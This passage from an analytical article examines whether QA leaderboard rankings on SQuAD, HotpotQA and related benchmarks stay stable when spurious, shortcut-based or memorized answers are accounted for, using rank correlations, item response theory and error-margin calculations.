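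Agreement this high is easier to reach when the methods differ a lot, and their exact match on SQuAD ranged from 64.9% to 89.1%. But the methods' rankings on the bAbI tasks, where most scored either nearly perfectly or near chance, agreed poorly with their rankings on SQuAD.

One of their experiments shows how a ranking can be stable even if many answers are spurious. They built a benchmark, FuzzySyntheticQA, in which each passage is 150 words drawn at random. To make a question, a program takes up to ten words around a hidden answer, replaces some with related words, shuffles neighbouring words and drops about a fifth. The passages have no meaning, so a model can only look for a similar group of words. Yet the older methods, those without pretraining, ranked much as they did on SQuAD.

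Those methods could therefore have achieved their SQuAD rankings through better word matching alone. They may also have been better at reading comprehension, since the two skills could easily improve together.

The agreement did not hold for pretrained models such as BERT, because pretraining did not raise scores on FuzzySyntheticQA. When Liu and colleagues made the questions from real Wikipedia passages instead of random words, τ for these models was −0.19. On SQuAD, pretraining evidently added more than this kind of fuzzy matching, though what it added could still include other shortcuts.

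Their comparison also includes one benchmark that had already been filtered. ReCoRD, a set of news passages with fill-in-the-blank questions, excludes every question that SAN, a strong model of 2018, answered correctly. Its τ with SQuAD was 0.79. The two benchmarks' rankings agreed closely for methods stronger than SAN and poorly for weaker ones. This would be expected if the filter had removed most of the questions that separate weak models from each other, leaving them with low scores that are a poor guide to their order.

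### The HotpotQA leaderboard with evidence counted

HotpotQA's leaderboard allows a more direct comparison because it scores both the answer and the supporting sentences. *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* (Schuff, Adel and colleagues, 2022) reports scores for 24 systems, ten of which were also rated by people. In the table, the gap is answer F1 minus joint F1, calculated before rounding. Ranks are among all 24 systems, with the rank by answer F1 given first and the rank by joint F1 second. Usability is a questionnaire score out of 100.

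| System | Answer F1 | Joint F1 | Gap | Rank | Usability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FE2H on ALBERT | 84.4 | 76.5 | 7.9 | 1 → 1 | 97.5 |
| AMGN | 82.8 | 74.2 | 8.6 | 3 → 6 | 86.7 |
| Longformer | 81.3 | 73.2 | 8.1 | 9 → 9 | 86.7 |
| S2G-large | 80.2 | 72.3 | 8.0 | 12 → 12 | 88.3 |
| HGN | 79.4 | 71.0 | 8.3 | 14 → 14 | 90.0 |
| Text-CAN | 74.0 | 66.0 | 8.0 | 16 → 16 | 86.7 |
| SAE | 72.8 | 62.9 | 9.9 | 17 → 17 | 86.7 |
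| IRC | 72.5 | 59.2 | 13.3 | 18 → 21 | 83.3 |
| DecompRC | 69.8 | 45.2 | 24.6 | 21 → 24 | 78.3 |
| GRN | 66.7 | 58.5 | 8.2 | 23 → 22 | 68.3 |

Scoring evidence as well as answers hardly changes the ranking. Only 13 of the 276 pairs of systems swap order (Kendall's τ = 0.91), and no system moves more than three places. AMGN drops three places because six systems have answer scores within a point of each other. DecompRC's fall means little because only its answer scores were reported. IRC's fall is more interesting, but part of its penalty is for selecting too many sentences, an average of 2.9 per question compared with 2.4 in the reference evidence. Joint F1 also differs from filtered accuracy, since a model can guess an answer and still select the right sentences.

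The answer-location score, which checks whether the answer lies inside the named evidence, ranks the models very differently. S2G-large, fourth of the ten on answers, comes last with 0.12. The right evidence usually contains the right answer, so that figure is hard to believe for a system with 80.2% F1 on answers and 87.6% on evidence. Schuff and colleagues had no access to answer positions, so they searched the evidence for the answer's text. If S2G-large returned its answers in lower case, for example, F1 would ignore the difference, but a search for the exact text could fail.

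The human ratings also give a different order, with HGN second and AMGN level with three other systems. But only five people rated each system, and they judged how useful it was, not whether its answers were lucky. Seven of the ten systems received higher usability scores than the reference answers shown with the reference evidence (83.3). These ratings are a reason to doubt that joint F1 measures what users want, but they don't help much in deciding which system guessed more.

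Schuff and colleagues suggest ranking systems on several scores without combining them. A system shares first place unless another is at least as good on every score and better on at least one. Under this rule, two models would share first place if one led on raw accuracy and the other on filtered accuracy. But with six human measures, eight of fifteen entries shared first place, including an artificial one that paired random answers with the right evidence. The rule therefore needs a short list of scores.

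### Weighting questions by what they reveal

Item response theory is another way to re-rank a leaderboard. Rodriguez, Barrow and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation Examples Are Not Equally Informative*, fitted it to the results of 161 systems on SQuAD 2.0's development questions. Their model resembles Vania and colleagues' but has no guessing parameter. One version instead adds a ceiling for questions that even strong systems can't get right.

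For the 115 systems that also had test results, the rankings by estimated ability and by exact match had a τ of 0.954 on the development questions and 0.947 on the test questions. The exact-match rankings on the two sets of questions had a τ of 0.953, so changing the scoring method changed the ranking about as much as changing the questions did.

This is evidence that the order is stable, but it doesn't test for lucky guesses, because the model of Rodriguez and colleagues still counts correct answers reached by shortcuts as ability. The model does identify questions that weaker systems get right more often than stronger ones, and these questions are usually flawed. The worst asks why the demand for rentals decreased, when the passage says that the number of quality rental units decreased.

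Changing the mix of questions can have a larger effect. *Benchmark Transparency* (2024) reports that resampling SQuAD's questions by traits such as difficulty and noise changed the scores and ranks of 125 models. A filter also changes the mix, so it would re-rank some models even if it removed no lucky answers.

### Where the order does change

Comparisons between models change most clearly when a test blocks one particular way of reaching the answer. Adding distracting sentences moved the BiDAF ensemble from third place to twelfth, and the split-evidence test erased nearly all of XLNet's lead over a much simpler network on HotpotQA.

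Memory is an especially likely cause, because models differ in what they have seen. Miller and colleagues found that scores on SQuAD's development and test questions matched closely for all but three of their models. Those three had trained on the development questions, whose answers are public. Any gain from that training was limited to those three models, so it could move them up the ranking, whereas a cue available to every model would not.

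Large language models are all trained on a lot of Wikipedia, but they don't memorize the same parts. When Fang and colleagues rewrote HotpotQA's passages to make the memorized answer wrong, DeepSeek-V3 went from three points ahead of GPT-4o to three points behind. With their simpler rewriting, DeepSeek-V3 stayed one point ahead. Claude 3 Haiku came third each time. The top two are close enough that their order depends on the rewriting used, so the reversal is only weak evidence that DeepSeek-V3 relied more on memorized answers.

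### How large a lead has to be

Published error margins usually account only for the sampling of questions. On the new Wikipedia test, for example, XLNet's 92.3% has a margin of about half a point either way. That margin does not reflect how many of the model's correct answers were spurious.

That extra uncertainty can easily exceed the lead. Suppose someone checks 100 correct answers each from models A and B by hand and finds 15 spurious ones for A and 10 for B. Counting such answers as wrong lowers A's accuracy to 72.3% and B's to 73.8%, so B now leads by about a point and a half. But with samples of 100, the 95% margin on that lead is almost 8 points either way, even if the uncorrected accuracies are exact and the checker makes no mistakes, so the check has not established which model is better.

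Checking more answers reduces the margin of error, but slowly. If 10% of each model's correct answers are spurious, A's true lead is 2.7 points, and a checker would need to examine about 660 correct answers from each model to bring the margin of error below that. Checking both models on the same questions should take fewer, because a cue that helps both adds nothing to the difference between them. If the checker is more suspicious of one model's answers than the other's, a larger sample will not remove that bias.

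Correcting scores is much less likely to reverse a large lead than a small one. If F1 is treated as the share of answers that are correct, and 10% of AllenNLP BiDAF's correct answers on SQuAD are spurious, XLNet would fall behind it only if more than 27% of its own correct answers were spurious. The evidence on cues suggests that a smaller share of stronger models' correct answers is spurious. XLNet leads XLNet-123 by only 0.2 points, so if 10% of XLNet-123's correct answers were spurious, XLNet would fall behind with a share above 10.2%. To confirm a lead that small by sampling, a checker would need about 190,000 correct answers from each model, but SQuAD's test set has only 9,533 questions. Checking every answer would show which model is ahead on those questions, but not on new ones.
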